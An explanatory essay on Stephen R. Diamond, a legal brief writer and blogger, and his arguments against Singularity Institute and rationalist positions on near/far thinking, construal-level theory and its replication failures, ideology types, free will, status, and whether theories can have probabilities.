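# Stephen R. Diamond's Criticisms of the Singularity Institute and Rationalist Claims

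## Who is Stephen R. Diamond, and whom was he arguing with?

Stephen R. Diamond ghostwrites legal briefs for other lawyers and holds a doctorate in psychology. From about 2009, he used his blog and other people's comment sections to argue with a group of writers who expected machines to surpass human intelligence and feared that this could lead to human extinction. The group centred on the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its ideas spread largely through two websites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose regulars became known as rationalists. Diamond disagreed with them about how people should think about the distant future, whether a theory can have a probability, and several of Yudkowsky's arguments. He is not a computer scientist, and little of his writing is about AI.

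### A brief writer with two blogs

In the profile beside his essay *The raw-experience dogma* (2012), Diamond calls himself a "supplier of legal theories". He writes briefs and motion papers for attorneys, and was previously an appellate attorney at a large Los Angeles firm. His law degree is from the University of Denver. He tells prospective clients that other brief writers also research thoroughly, but says he adds brevity and polish.

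His legal-writing blog, Disputed Issues, goes back to at least 2008, and much of it concerns punctuation. In *When To Dash* (2008), he argues that dashes can always replace a pair of parenthetical commas without harming the sentence, but that commas cannot always replace dashes, an observation he says is apparently new. Later entries draw more on psychology. Lawyers tend to bury their important points in the middle of sentences, and *Psychological roots of writers' resistance to clarity* (2013) traces the habit to unease about power. Diamond argues there that clarity depends on emphasis, which is a kind of force, and that people are ambivalent about using force on a reader. He typically argues this way, starting with a small practical question, applying a general psychological theory, and drawing a conclusion he thinks nobody has drawn before.

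Diamond's prose is dense, sometimes deliberately. In a December 2012 entry, from the same run of posts as *A comma puzzle* (2012), he explained why he had written a very long sentence about Marx on his other blog. He said its ideas were commonplace, and he had packed them into one sentence so that they would not distract from the ideas he considered his own.

The other blog was Juridical Coherence, which Diamond announced on Disputed Issues in November 2008 with the subtitle "Legal Theory on Framework Issues". He later dropped the word "Legal" because the essays also cover the death penalty, the police, social status, happiness, cosmology and the concept of belief. They are short and numbered, with decimals for the members of a series, so 10.0 opens a series on free will and 10.1.1 continues it. The latest known essay is number 27.2, *Epistemological implications of a reduction of theoretical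 implausibility to cognitive dissonance* (July 2017). In it, he rejects the view that rational confidence in a theory is a probability.

When a reader or correspondent caught a mistake, Diamond often revised the essay and added a dated note of the change. As a result, early commenters were sometimes answering a different text from the one now on the blog. In July 2013, for example, he revised *Can infinite quantities exist?* (2013) to make clear that one of its principles covers only "actual sets", meaning sets of existing things. The LessWrong copy still has the older wording, which refers simply to sets.

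### Free will, Marx and raw experience

Diamond calls himself a hard determinist, meaning he holds that genuine free will is an illusion. His series on the subject begins with *Free Will and Legal Intent* (2010), which opens with a hypothetical case. A man hates his wife, and only cowardice keeps him from killing her. While cleaning his gun, he accidentally shoots and kills her. The law would ordinarily treat this as negligent homicide or manslaughter. Diamond asks whether the man's unconscious wish should make him guilty of anything more.

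His answer relies on experiments by Benjamin Libet, who found in the 1980s that the brain activity leading to a movement begins before the person experiences deciding to move. Diamond reasons that a cause must come before its effect, so if the experienced decision comes after the brain has started the act, it cannot cause the act, and the universal feeling that it does is an illusion. Libet himself believed in free will and proposed that a person can still veto the act in the time that remains. Diamond replies that a veto is also an act and also begins unconsciously.

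This relies heavily on one kind of experiment. Libet's subjects made small movements at moments of their own choosing, with nothing at stake, which is very different from committing a crime after planning it for a month. A person may deliberate on Monday and act on Friday, and a short delay on Friday does not show that Monday's thinking had no effect. One commenter on a later essay asked Diamond whether he was certain that Libet's data could support his argument.

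Diamond concluded that rejecting free will, usually seen as a case for leniency, could lead to more punishment. If nobody originates their own acts, nobody deserves punishment, and he welcomed the end of retribution. But deterrence then becomes the main reason to punish, and it supplies no principle about whom the state may punish, so only expediency limits how many people the state locks up.

He returned to the subject in *Another refutation of compatibilism* (2012). Compatibilism is the view that free will and determinism can both be true, because acting freely only means acting as one intends. Diamond attacks it with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. An infallible predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It also puts $1 million in an opaque box, but only if it foresees that the player will take just that box. The money is already in place when the player chooses, so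 taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Yet everyone who takes both gets $1,000, and everyone who takes only the opaque box gets $1 million.

Newcomb's problem was popular among the rationalists, and Yudkowsky firmly favoured taking only the opaque box. Diamond mentions neither Yudkowsky nor the rationalists in the essay, and he doesn't argue for either choice. He thinks the puzzle contradicts itself, because the predictor is not infallible if the player can really choose against the prediction. He then changes the rules so that the predictor announces beforehand that the player will take only the opaque box. The player now has a reason to take both, since that would add $1,000 to the million. But the predictor is never wrong, so the player's hand must reach for only the opaque box while the player intends to take both, much as a person might carry out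 a hypnotic suggestion against their will. If that is possible, Diamond argues, intention does not govern action even in ordinary life, and compatibilists can no longer call any action free.

Diamond first published the essay without the announcement. A reader called Joseph asked whether the player hears the prediction, and Diamond said no. After more questions, Diamond realized that his argument requires the player to hear it, admitted the error and corrected the text.

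Even in its corrected form, Diamond's argument requires that an infallible announcer be possible, and the story of the boxes does not establish that. A two-line computer program could read a forecast of its own output and print something else. The program is deterministic, yet no forecast announced to it can be right. The natural conclusion is that an infallible announcer is impossible for such a program, not that some hidden force must sometimes make it print what was forecast. An infallible announcer may also be impossible for a contrary human being. Another commenter objected that the puzzle assumes determinism from the start, because a perfect predictor can exist only in a deterministic world.

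His economics is Marxian, and in *Capitalism and socialism express conflicting reciprocity norms* (2012) he defends Marx's claim that the rate of profit must fall as capitalism matures. In Marx's theory, the value of a product is the labour that goes into it, and profit comes from paying workers less than the value they add. The rate of profit is s / (c + v), where s is the value workers add beyond their wages, c is the value of the machinery and materials used up, and v is wages. If s, c and v are all 50, the rate is 50 per cent. If mechanisation then raises c to 150 and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 25 per cent.

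Diamond calls the mathematics "almost-trivial" and says the real question is whether this quantity tracks the profits in a company's accounts. He argues that it roughly does, because governments cannot do much to replace it. In his view, a subsidy large enough to change what makes business profitable would shift wealth from some capitalists to others, breaking up the class whose support keeps the system legitimate. Most economists reject the labour theory of value, on which his argument rests, and the arithmetic produces a falling rate only if mechanisation does not also raise the surplus that each worker produces.

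Diamond's denial that qualia exist also shapes the blog. Qualia are raw experiences, such as the felt redness of red. As with free will, he refuses to count the strength of an intuition as evidence, even when almost everyone shares it. He acknowledges the limits of his expertise but is less modest about his conclusions. He says he is not a serious student of decision theory, and in *Can infinite quantities exist?* he disclaims competence in physics but then proposes a model of the cosmos.

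### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Much of this would have been familiar to the people Diamond argued with, who were also mostly materialists, read the psychology of cognitive bias and distrusted common sense. Many of them first gathered on Overcoming Bias, the blog of Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky began writing there in 2006 and over the next few years wrote many essays on rationality, science and AI. In 2009 those essays became the foundation of LessWrong, a community site where any member could post and readers voted on what they read. Hanson continued Overcoming Bias as his own blog.

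Diamond both drew on Hanson's ideas and argued against them. He took from Hanson the terms "near mode" and "far mode", for concrete and abstract thinking, and made them central to his own work. Overcoming Bias also led him to a study he used in his advice to lawyers. It described what its researchers called the presenter's paradox, in which a writer adds up the quality of the arguments but the audience averages it, so a weak argument drags down a good brief. In a 2013 essay, Diamond disputed the idea, for which he cited Hanson, that one person's gain in status is always another's loss. That may be true of military rank, where promoting half the captains to major makes being a major worth less. But prestige, in Diamond's view, adds up a person's standing in many separate hierarchies, so a whole population can gain or lose it at once. Two years later he based a theory of consciousness partly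 on a suggestion about happiness that Hanson had already withdrawn.

Hanson himself disputed the Singularity Institute's central forecast. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would get better at doing so, and could go from modest ability to far beyond human level in a very short time. Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations across the whole economy, with no single project getting far ahead of the rest. They debated this on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and the Institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Anyone who read Hanson every day, as Diamond seems to have done, could therefore find ongoing criticism of the Institute from within the same community.

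In those years, the Institute's staff argued that a superhuman AI would not share human values unless its designers knew how to build them in. Nobody yet knew how, they said, and the work had to be finished before such a machine existed. They called the goal "Friendly AI" and argued that, because the whole human future was at stake, a donation to this research could do more good than almost any other. The Institute was small, with a budget of under a million dollars a year for part of this period, and it was seeking money and talented researchers.

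The best-known challenge to that request came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he objected to the Institute's arguments and to its competence as an organisation. One complaint was that it had neglected "tool" AI, software that works out an answer and leaves people to act on it. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and said the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this candour in the Institute's favour. Muehlhauser still defended the Institute as a good use of charitable money in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*.

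The Institute's director conceded that it had not yet set out parts of its case properly in 2012. Anyone who wanted to dispute it therefore had to piece the position together from blog posts and comment threads, as Diamond was doing at the time.

MIRI's leaders have since come to doubt that technical research will be ready in time, and have turned to persuading the public and governments. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development.

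Diamond took part in these discussions under more than one name. On LessWrong, he posted copies of essays from Juridical Coherence as "metaphysicist". They include *The raw experience dogma* and *The supposedly hard problem of consciousness and the nonexistence of sense data* (August 2012), which links back to the original. He also used "srdiamond", a shortened form of his name that his blog profile confirms is his. In at least one long debate about randomness and quantum mechanics, he signed with his full name. An account with almost the same name as "metaphysicist", whose posts appear under *All of Metaphysicist's Comments + Replies*, has no known connection with him.

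Diamond has no known book or paper on AI. He worked out his arguments in essays, which survive in full, many with the comments beneath them. Most of his remarks about the Singularity Institute itself are in comment threads, where he was usually answering one person on one point.

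## How did he use near and far thinking against visions of the future?

In May 2012, a reader of Juridical Coherence asked Diamond where transhumanism belonged in his new classification of political ideologies. Transhumanists want technology to carry people beyond their present biological limits, and their hopes overlapped with those of many rationalists. Diamond's brief answer makes little sense without the classification, which he based on construal-level theory, a theory in social psychology about when people think abstractly or concretely. That theory has since done badly in much larger tests by psychologists.

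### How distance might change thinking

In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people represent an event differently depending on how far away in time it is. For a distant event they use a high-level construal, a simple outline of the features that give the event its meaning, while for a near one they use a low-level construal, which adds context and incidental detail. A researcher might think of next year's study as "advancing science" and of today's as "entering the data collected this morning". Trope and Liberman expected people to think more abstractly about things that are distant in other ways too, such as faraway places, strangers and hypothetical events.

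People usually know less about the distant future, so their predictions about it should be less accurate. Yet Trope and Liberman concluded from the theory that people may predict the distant future with as much confidence as the near future, or even more. A high-level construal leaves out the incidental details that often make people doubt a prediction.

Liberman, Sagristano and Trope (2002), in *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal*, describe an early test of the prediction that distance leads people to use broader categories. They gave 84 New York University students four scenarios, including a camping trip and a yard sale, each with a list of 38 objects to sort into as many groups as they liked. Some students imagined the events happening within days, and the others imagined them happening the following year. As predicted, students who imagined distant events made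 fewer groups on average (5.90) than those who imagined near ones (7.06). In one scenario, about moving into a new apartment, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Hanson took up the theory on Overcoming Bias. In his summary, people in far mode tend to assume that things are further away in time, space and social distance, and to sort them into fewer categories. A summary on LessWrong also links far mode with "confident predictions", risk-taking and global, symbolic concerns. A sceptic could easily use that list to criticise people who expected superhuman AI to decide humanity's fate.

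### What happened when psychologists repeated the experiments

When Diamond was writing, the evidence that psychological distance affects abstraction looked good. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg and colleagues, 2015) combined 267 experiments from 106 papers and found a reliable, medium-sized effect. But a summary of published experiments will exaggerate an effect if researchers mostly publish their successes. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 and corrected for this, the estimated effect fell to nearly zero. *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, had already found no credible evidence in the published results and predicted that a planned replication would find the same.

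Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) reported that replication in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. Their 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, whereas the median earlier experiment had 70 participants. To test distance in time, they repeated Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiment. Participants imagined 19 activities taking place either tomorrow or next year, and chose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house".

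People who imagined next year chose the abstract description an average of 9.41 times out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. The gap was 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. Distance in space and unlikelihood had effects of 0.04 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. Social distance had an effect of 0.27 in the direction opposite to the prediction, but it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the abstract descriptions' tendency to sound nicer.

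*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a psychology conference in Budapest, reported on a second project that supports the same conclusion. Researchers picked 20 published studies at random and repeated them with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate.

The theory still has defenders. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the multi-laboratory project, attributes the project's result to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing descriptions of distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both show an effect of time. Inattention cannot explain much, because the estimate for time stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues dropped the participants who had misunderstood the task. Criticism of the project's measurements is a stronger defence, and a second commentary,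 *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also makes it. The questionnaire covers only the difference between why people do something and how they do it, so the project did not retest the sorting of camping gear. An effect of time may well exist, but it is probably far smaller than Hanson and Diamond had reason to think.

### Four kinds of ideology

Diamond published his classification of ideologies on Juridical Coherence in March 2012. He thought the left–right line already described the goals of ideologies, and he wanted to describe the mental processes behind them. He asked whether an ideology's followers think abstractly or concretely, both about the issues and about the means they propose.

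| | Concrete means | Abstract means |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete issues | Managerialism: the Obama administration saw too few people with private health insurance and required people to buy it | Demagogism: National Socialism fixed on the wealth and alleged influence of Jewish bankers and proposed an Aryan-dominated world |
| Abstract issues | Monomaniacalism: libertarians care about liberty and propose cuts to taxes and spending | Utopianism: the far left wants to end oppression and exploitation through a communistic system |

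Diamond assumed that abstract and concrete thinking are whole mindsets, so that prompting one part of a mindset brings on the rest. Managerialism and Utopianism each stay within one mindset. Managerialists get things done but have no long-term vision, and Diamond doubted that they could reindustrialise a country during a depression. The other two types need both mindsets at once, and he thought the mindsets would interfere with each other.

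He explained the interference in *Utopianism, Demagogism, and Managerialism are left, right, and center* (2012). He argued that people think about their goals and values in far mode and judge importance by those goals, so whatever they think about abstractly seems more important to them. Utopians are strongly committed to both their issues and their means, and Managerialists are weakly committed to both. People with a mismatched ideology hold rigidly to the abstract half and treat the concrete half as a matter of convenience.

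Diamond's example of a Demagogist movement was the Tea Party, an American movement that protested against taxes and government spending. It attacked Obama both for endangering medical benefits for the old and for refusing to cut the budget. Diamond thought the contradiction did not trouble its members because they were really committed to an abstract means, privatising government. Monomaniacalists instead hold to one grand issue and change their means as needed. Diamond's example was Ron Paul, the libertarian congressman, whose critics called him an opportunist for his choice of allies.

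Paul's critics also called him rigid because he refused to vote for any appropriations bill, whereas Diamond's theory predicts flexibility about means. Diamond answered that a refusal is negative and that "negation is concrete and affirmance is abstract", but he gave no evidence for this. A year later, in *Why ideology types and the political spectrum match* (2013), he argued that ideologies conceal what their followers care about most. Socialist parties, for example, proclaimed revolutionary aims to get better terms in bargaining over modest reforms. On this account, Paul's talk of liberty concealed a fixation on the gold standard and on voting against tax bills. The theory is very hard to refute because it can accommodate both the flexibility about means that marked a Monomaniacalist in 2012 and the rigidity about means that a Monomaniacalist hid in the 2013 version.

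The sorting is also looser than the table suggests. Diamond counts the Tea Party's proposal to privatise government functions as an abstract means, but the libertarian proposal to cut taxes and spending as a concrete one. He associates central planning with abstract thinking because it involves five-year plans, yet he classes Stalinism as Monomaniacal because nationalising industry in one country is concrete. He gives no rule that would lead two people to put the same movement in the same cell.

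The replication results further weaken the idea of a mismatch. In the 2013 essay, Diamond described Monomaniacalism as concrete but oriented to the future, and acknowledged that abstraction and distance don't always go together. If the two are barely connected, it is natural to pair a distant goal with a concrete plan, as people do when they save for retirement every month.

### Where transhumanism fits

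The reader who asked about transhumanism also asked about bioconservatism, the view that society should restrain technologies that alter human nature. Diamond replied that he didn't "know a great deal about either". He said transhumanism "uses far-mode issues" and that its means are "typically concrete--extrapolated technical progress". Bioconservatives also look to the future, but to hold it back, and he would class them as Managerialist if they propose concrete prohibitions.

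Diamond did not name a type for transhumanism, but his table suggests it would be Monomaniacal, the type that combines abstract issues with concrete means. If so, his theory would lead him to expect transhumanists to be rigid about their vision and flexible about how to reach it. This seems to fit a remark in his 2013 essay that ideologies draw on occupational habits of thought as well as class interests, and that engineers are prone to Monomaniacalist thinking. He thought a very rich engineer would make an unlikely ideologist, since his interests would pull him towards Managerialism. Diamond offered no evidence about engineers and did not mention transhumanists or the Singularity Institute in that essay.

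Extrapolated progress is an odd kind of means because, unlike a tax cut, it isn't something a government can simply enact. A transhumanist who relies on a trend in computing is predicting that it will continue, and the way to test that prediction is to look at the trend and the reasons it might stop.

The same goes for the rest of transhumanism. Even if its supporters are Monomaniacal, that doesn't show whether medicine will greatly extend human life or machines will surpass human intelligence. Diamond did not claim that it does, since he set out to classify how people think, not to judge whether they are right. Such a claim would also have been awkward for him, because his own economics is Marxian and his table puts communism under Utopianism.

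A better argument starts from overconfidence. If distance makes people leave out the details that would have worried them, then a confident story about the distant future should be trusted less, however good it sounds. This is a reason for less confidence, not for believing the opposite, and it applies equally to someone who is certain that machines will never surpass people. The argument also doesn't need construal-level theory, because experts' poor record at predicting politics and society justifies caution whether or not far mode exists. Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock reviewed that record in a 2011 debate on forecasting, which Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway* (2011) summarises.

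### Does far mode exist to impress people?

In the same debate, Hanson argued that most people have little interest in whether predictions are accurate, because predictions are often about affiliation rather than knowing the future. This matches his larger theory of far mode, which he called *homo hypocritus*. As Diamond describes it, humans evolved near mode to see things as they are in order to act, and far mode, which deals with ideals, to present themselves as they wanted others to see them.

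One reader of Overcoming Bias took this to mean that people really want what they choose in near mode, and that far thinking is "just complicated machinery for signaling to others". Another thought Hanson was warning against a society that enforces far-mode ideals, and suggested that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI might create one. Hanson's theory is a stronger argument against grand visions than anything in Diamond's table, because if people evolved far mode to look good, a moving account of humanity's future is suspect from the start.

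Diamond rejected it anyway. In *Abstract construal is offline thinking* (2014), he borrowed a distinction from the linguist Derek Bickerton. Online thinking needs something present to trigger it, as an itch triggers scratching, while offline thinking can start from within. Diamond argued that language made offline thinking possible. Once early humans had a word for the woolly mammoth, they could think about mammoths when none were around, and syntax later let them think about anything. In his view, abstract thought mainly serves foresight because it picks out the causes that matter in the long run, provided people keep checking it against concrete facts.

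Diamond's main objection to Hanson was that people usually signal face to face. A person trying to impress someone watches that person's reactions and adjusts, which takes near-mode thinking. Diamond argued that if evolution separated the modes to keep practical knowledge from contaminating self-presentation, it failed, because the two are "richly contaminated".

Hanson could reply that this confuses the setting of a boast with its subject. A hunter who promises to be brave next winter reads his listeners' faces in near mode, but the promise is easy to make because the event is distant. Diamond himself supplied what he considered the strongest argument for Hanson's side, which is that people often argue to justify themselves, as though answering an accuser, rather than to find the truth. He proposed instead that evolution favoured good deliberators, who form opinions and defend them in a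 group. This view is closer to Hanson's than Diamond seems to have noticed, because someone who argues well in front of a group also impresses it.

Foresight has better support in everyday behaviour. When Hanson suggested that near-mode choices generally balance values against practical limits, several readers objected. One pointed out that people drink too much and skip the gym when the choice is immediate, but arrange automatic savings and hand over their car keys when they plan ahead. Such far thinking changes what people do, which would be surprising if it were only for show. Trope and Liberman had a simpler explanation than either Hanson or Diamond. People usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, so they get used to thinking about distant events in outline and keep doing so even when the details are available.

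Diamond returned to the question in *Cognitive Dissonance: The Glue of the Mind* (2017). He noted that people can hold contradictory abstract beliefs, which had led "at least one commentator", presumably Hanson, to explain such beliefs as signaling. He replied that signaling could not work unless concrete beliefs kept abstract ones in check to a substantial degree. This objection is stronger than the one about face-to-face talk, since listeners have little reason to care about professed ideals that never affect conduct. But it limits Hanson's theory more than it refutes it, because a signal can be partly reliable and still flatter the sender. By then, Diamond had also changed his own account somewhat, and now held that abstract thought mainly strengthens or weakens the motives behind concrete action.

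### Status, happiness and what he owed Hanson

Hanson is not known to have answered any of this. The clearest trace of Diamond on Hanson's site, Overcoming Bias, is a 2012 thread in which readers asked how near and far mode relate to Daniel Kahneman's System 1 (fast, intuitive thinking) and System 2 (slow, analytical thinking). The archive has lost the commenters' names, but one of them linked to *The deeper solution to the mystery of moralism* (2012) as "my essay", which Diamond had published on Juridical Coherence. He told the others that the two distinctions do not correspond. He added that Hanson need not rush to explain the connection, since the psychologists had not done so and "I, after all, want to beat him to it". The essay uses the connection to argue that believing in free will and objective morality can lead people to choose what they do not want.

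Their disagreement over whether status is zero-sum had political consequences. If status is zero-sum, struggles over inequality are a waste, and everyone would be better off accepting their position. Diamond cited Hanson's post *Inequality talk is about grabbing* as an example of this view. In *Status inflation and deflation* (2013), Diamond showed how prestige adds up by describing a lieutenant who has less rank than his major but better grades, a richer family and the presidency of a club the major belongs to.

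Adding scores does not settle the matter, though, because if every hierarchy has one top place and one bottom place, the total across all of them stays fixed however people combine their scores. Diamond saw part of the problem and conceded that prestige could still be zero-sum if people formed alliances only to compete with other alliances. His case therefore depends on the claim that prestige measures a person's value as an ally and that people also formed alliances to find food and raise children. Everyone in a group can become a more useful ally at the same time, so by that definition everyone's prestige can rise, but Hanson could answer this by saying that he means something else by status.

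In *The dismal employment picture* (2013), Diamond used status to explain why automation now reduces employment, and he credited Overcoming Bias with influencing his thinking about status. He argued that fewer people work in factories and more work in shops, restaurants and nursing homes, where wages are low because serving others carries low status. Demand then grows too slowly to create enough new jobs. He proposed bringing personal services under the state, because government employment confers status, but he saw no practical way to do it.

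Hanson had suggested, then withdrew the suggestion, that happiness evolved to signal satisfaction with one's group. He had pointed to the smile, which expresses both joy and submission, and to pain as a cry for help. In *Consciousness, communication, and the pursuit of happiness* (2015), Diamond went further and proposed that people are conscious of whatever it was useful for their ancestors to tell one another. He described consciousness as "fundamentally an instrument of communication rather than of thought", though nine months earlier, arguing against Hanson, he had called language more a vehicle for thought than a tool for communication.

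## Why did he deny that theories have probabilities?

In 2017, Diamond argued against the idea, basic to most rationalists, that a reasonable person's confidence in any claim is a probability. He made his case in *Epistemological implications of a reduction of theoretical implausibility to cognitive dissonance* and posted a copy to LessWrong, where few readers were likely to agree. He offered a psychological account of why people find ideas implausible and a separate argument about the polls before the 2016 US presidential election.

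### Confidence as a number

Bayesians, as people who hold this view call themselves, treat probability as a degree of confidence. They can therefore give a probability even to a scientific theory, which is simply true or false. Bayes' rule tells them how much to change it when evidence arrives:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / [P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | not T) × P(not T)]

P(T) is the prior, the probability of the theory before seeing the evidence. P(E | T) is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, and P(T | E) is the probability of the theory after seeing the evidence.

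In 1859, for example, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet, later called Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Suppose a colleague gave Vulcan a 20 per cent chance of existing and then heard that someone had seen a dark spot cross the Sun. Suppose also that such a report was 90 per cent likely if Vulcan existed and 30 per cent likely if it didn't, since people can mistake sunspots for planets. The new probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 per cent.

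### Implausibility as discomfort

Diamond's alternative comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the classic experiment. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people a boring task, then paid some $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant it was interesting. Those paid $1 were more likely to say afterwards that they had found it interesting. Those paid $20 had a good reason to lie, but someone who had lied for $1 could reduce the conflict by deciding that the task hadn't been so dull.

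Diamond thought that an implausible theory makes people uncomfortable, and that they relieve the discomfort by changing their beliefs, which then fit together better. He concluded that implausibility is a form of dissonance, which arises when abstract ideas (far mode) interfere with concrete activity (near mode). He thought this also explained why scientists adopt theories that go beyond their evidence, even though infinitely many theories would fit the same facts. In his view, scientists need a framework to work in, and a good theory provides one and energises their work.

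But reducing dissonance often leads people away from the truth, as it did the people who talked themselves into enjoying a dull task. The discomfort a theory causes therefore can't measure how much confidence it deserves. Diamond argued that to turn plausibility into rational confidence, people would need an independent reason to call one theory more rational than another. He didn't object to probability itself, and had used it in an argument against infinite quantities. But he restricted it to relative frequencies, meaning how often something happens in a series of cases, which people work out in near mode. There is no series of universes in which to count how often Newton's physics is true, so on his view the theory has no probability.

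Diamond wrote that scientific theories rest on experiment and are more plausible than religious ones, but that "we can't say that scientific theories are more probable than religious theories". He admitted that he found this consequence of his view counter-intuitive.

A Bayesian can answer that Bayes' rule is a standard for how people should reason, so facts about how they do reason cannot refute it, any more than common mistakes in addition refute arithmetic. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Modeling the incoherence of coherence based reasoning* uses the rule as such a standard. It simulates a legal decision-maker who exaggerates the strength of each piece of evidence to suit what he already thinks. This pull towards coherence is a bias because it makes him far more confident than Bayes' rule justifies.

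Diamond could still ask what it means for an abstract theory to be probable, but a better reason for doubt than his is that Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence if the theory is false. That probability depends on every other explanation, including those nobody has thought of. Vulcan, the planet proposed in 1859 to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, turned out not to exist. General relativity explains the oddity, but Einstein didn't publish it until 1915, so no astronomer in 1859 could have calculated how likely anything was under that theory. Bayesians can avoid this problem by comparing two stated theories, which requires only their priors and predictions. But the comparison gives only the theories' relative probability, so it doesn't show how probable either one is.

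Diamond conceded that people must be able to rank theories by plausibility, since they choose between them, and that the ranking obeys at least one law of probability: two theories together are never more plausible than either one alone. He then pointed out that people often violate this law. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people who read a description of a politically active woman called Linda thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. If plausibility is only a feeling, these people are a counterexample to Diamond's law. If they are mistaken, there must be a standard of plausibility independent of the feeling, which Diamond said was missing.

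Bayesians can also use this concession against Diamond. In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox showed that numerical measures of plausibility can be rescaled to follow the laws of probability if they meet certain consistency conditions. Diamond had already said that people can rate rival theories on a single dimension, but Cox's proof requires more than a ranking. Diamond could still reject one of its conditions, such as the assumption that the plausibility of a claim determines the plausibility of its denial.

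### What should the forecasters have said in 2016?

Diamond's example was the election that Donald Trump had won the previous November. Pollsters broadly agreed on each candidate's chance of winning, he wrote, because they all used similar methods. But those methods assumed that people answer polls honestly, and he thought dishonest answers were, or at least might have been, the main reason for the error. He argued that there was no true probability that also accounted for the chance that the pollsters' model was wrong. In his view, pollsters can add information to a model, but they cannot adjust its result for the model's own fallibility.

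His facts were shaky. The people who published probabilities were mostly forecasters using other people's polls, and they disagreed considerably. FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71 per cent chance, the New York Times 85, HuffPost 98 and the Princeton Election Consortium 99. Two months before Diamond's essay, a committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research reported that some Trump voters had not revealed their choice beforehand, which could mean that they lied or that they decided late. The committee's other tests found no evidence of dishonesty. It put more weight on late decisions and on state polls that included too many college graduates and did not correct for it.

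Diamond's logic still holds after these corrections, because any false assumption would serve his purpose. But the disagreement among forecasters counts against him. FiveThirtyEight's figure was lower partly because its model adjusted for fallibility. It allowed for the polls in many states to be wrong in the same direction, and used the errors of past polls to estimate how large such a miss might be.

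The basic Bayesian adjustment weights a model's estimate by the forecaster's trust in the model. Suppose a model gives Clinton an 85 per cent chance of winning, and a forecaster has 90 per cent trust in the model and would otherwise call the race even. The forecaster's probability is then 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 81.5 per cent.

Diamond would probably ask where the 90 per cent came from. He granted that someone could adjust a forecast "intuitively", but said "there is nothing appropriate for an intuition to be about". A forecaster who is unsure about the 90 per cent could add another layer, but that layer would need a number too. The arithmetic still works with extra layers, since someone torn equally between 80 and 100 per cent trust still arrives at 81.5, but the layers don't supply a reason for the 90 per cent. Election forecasters have a short record of past errors to draw on. For a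 new kind of model, the figure may be little more than a guess.

Diamond's complaint is most serious for very small probabilities, because the guess affects them most. Cutting trust in the model from 90 to 70 per cent lowers Clinton's chance only to 74.5 per cent. But if a model gives Trump one chance in a thousand, then with 90 per cent trust in the model and an even race otherwise, his chance becomes about 5 per cent. That is some fifty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the guess.

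He did not mention AI in the essay, but by inference his argument would cover estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because there are no past cases to count and every estimate depends on disputed theories about how such machines would behave. It would rule out multiplying a probability of catastrophe by the number of lives at stake to decide how much to spend on prevention. It would not show that the danger is small, since "one in a million" would be as meaningless as "one in ten".

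### Bets and scores

Bayesians often defend degrees of belief with an argument about betting. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that a candidate will win and also 60 per cent confident that she will lose. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she wins, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if she loses. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and people can avoid it only if their confidence follows the laws of probability. This gives them what Diamond had asked for, a reason other than discomfort to prefer some combinations of beliefs to others.

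Consistent probabilities can still be wrong. A person who was 99 per cent sure that Vulcan existed and 1 per cent sure that it didn't would be perfectly consistent. *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* (Catonini and Lanzani, 2022) gives Dutch-book arguments even against people who update by Bayes' rule, if they start from a wrong model, which is the kind of mistake that worried Diamond. Bets on theories are also hard to settle. A bookmaker can pay out on whether a spot crosses the Sun on Tuesday, but there is never a day when he can pay out on whether general relativity is true.

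Scoring forecasts against events is a better answer to Diamond's point about intuition. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. When Clinton lost, a 98 per cent forecast that she would win scored 0.96, one of 85 per cent scored 0.72, and the adjusted 81.5 per cent scored 0.66. One election proves very little, but scores over hundreds of forecasts show whether someone's adjustments help, so the intuition behind those adjustments is about something.

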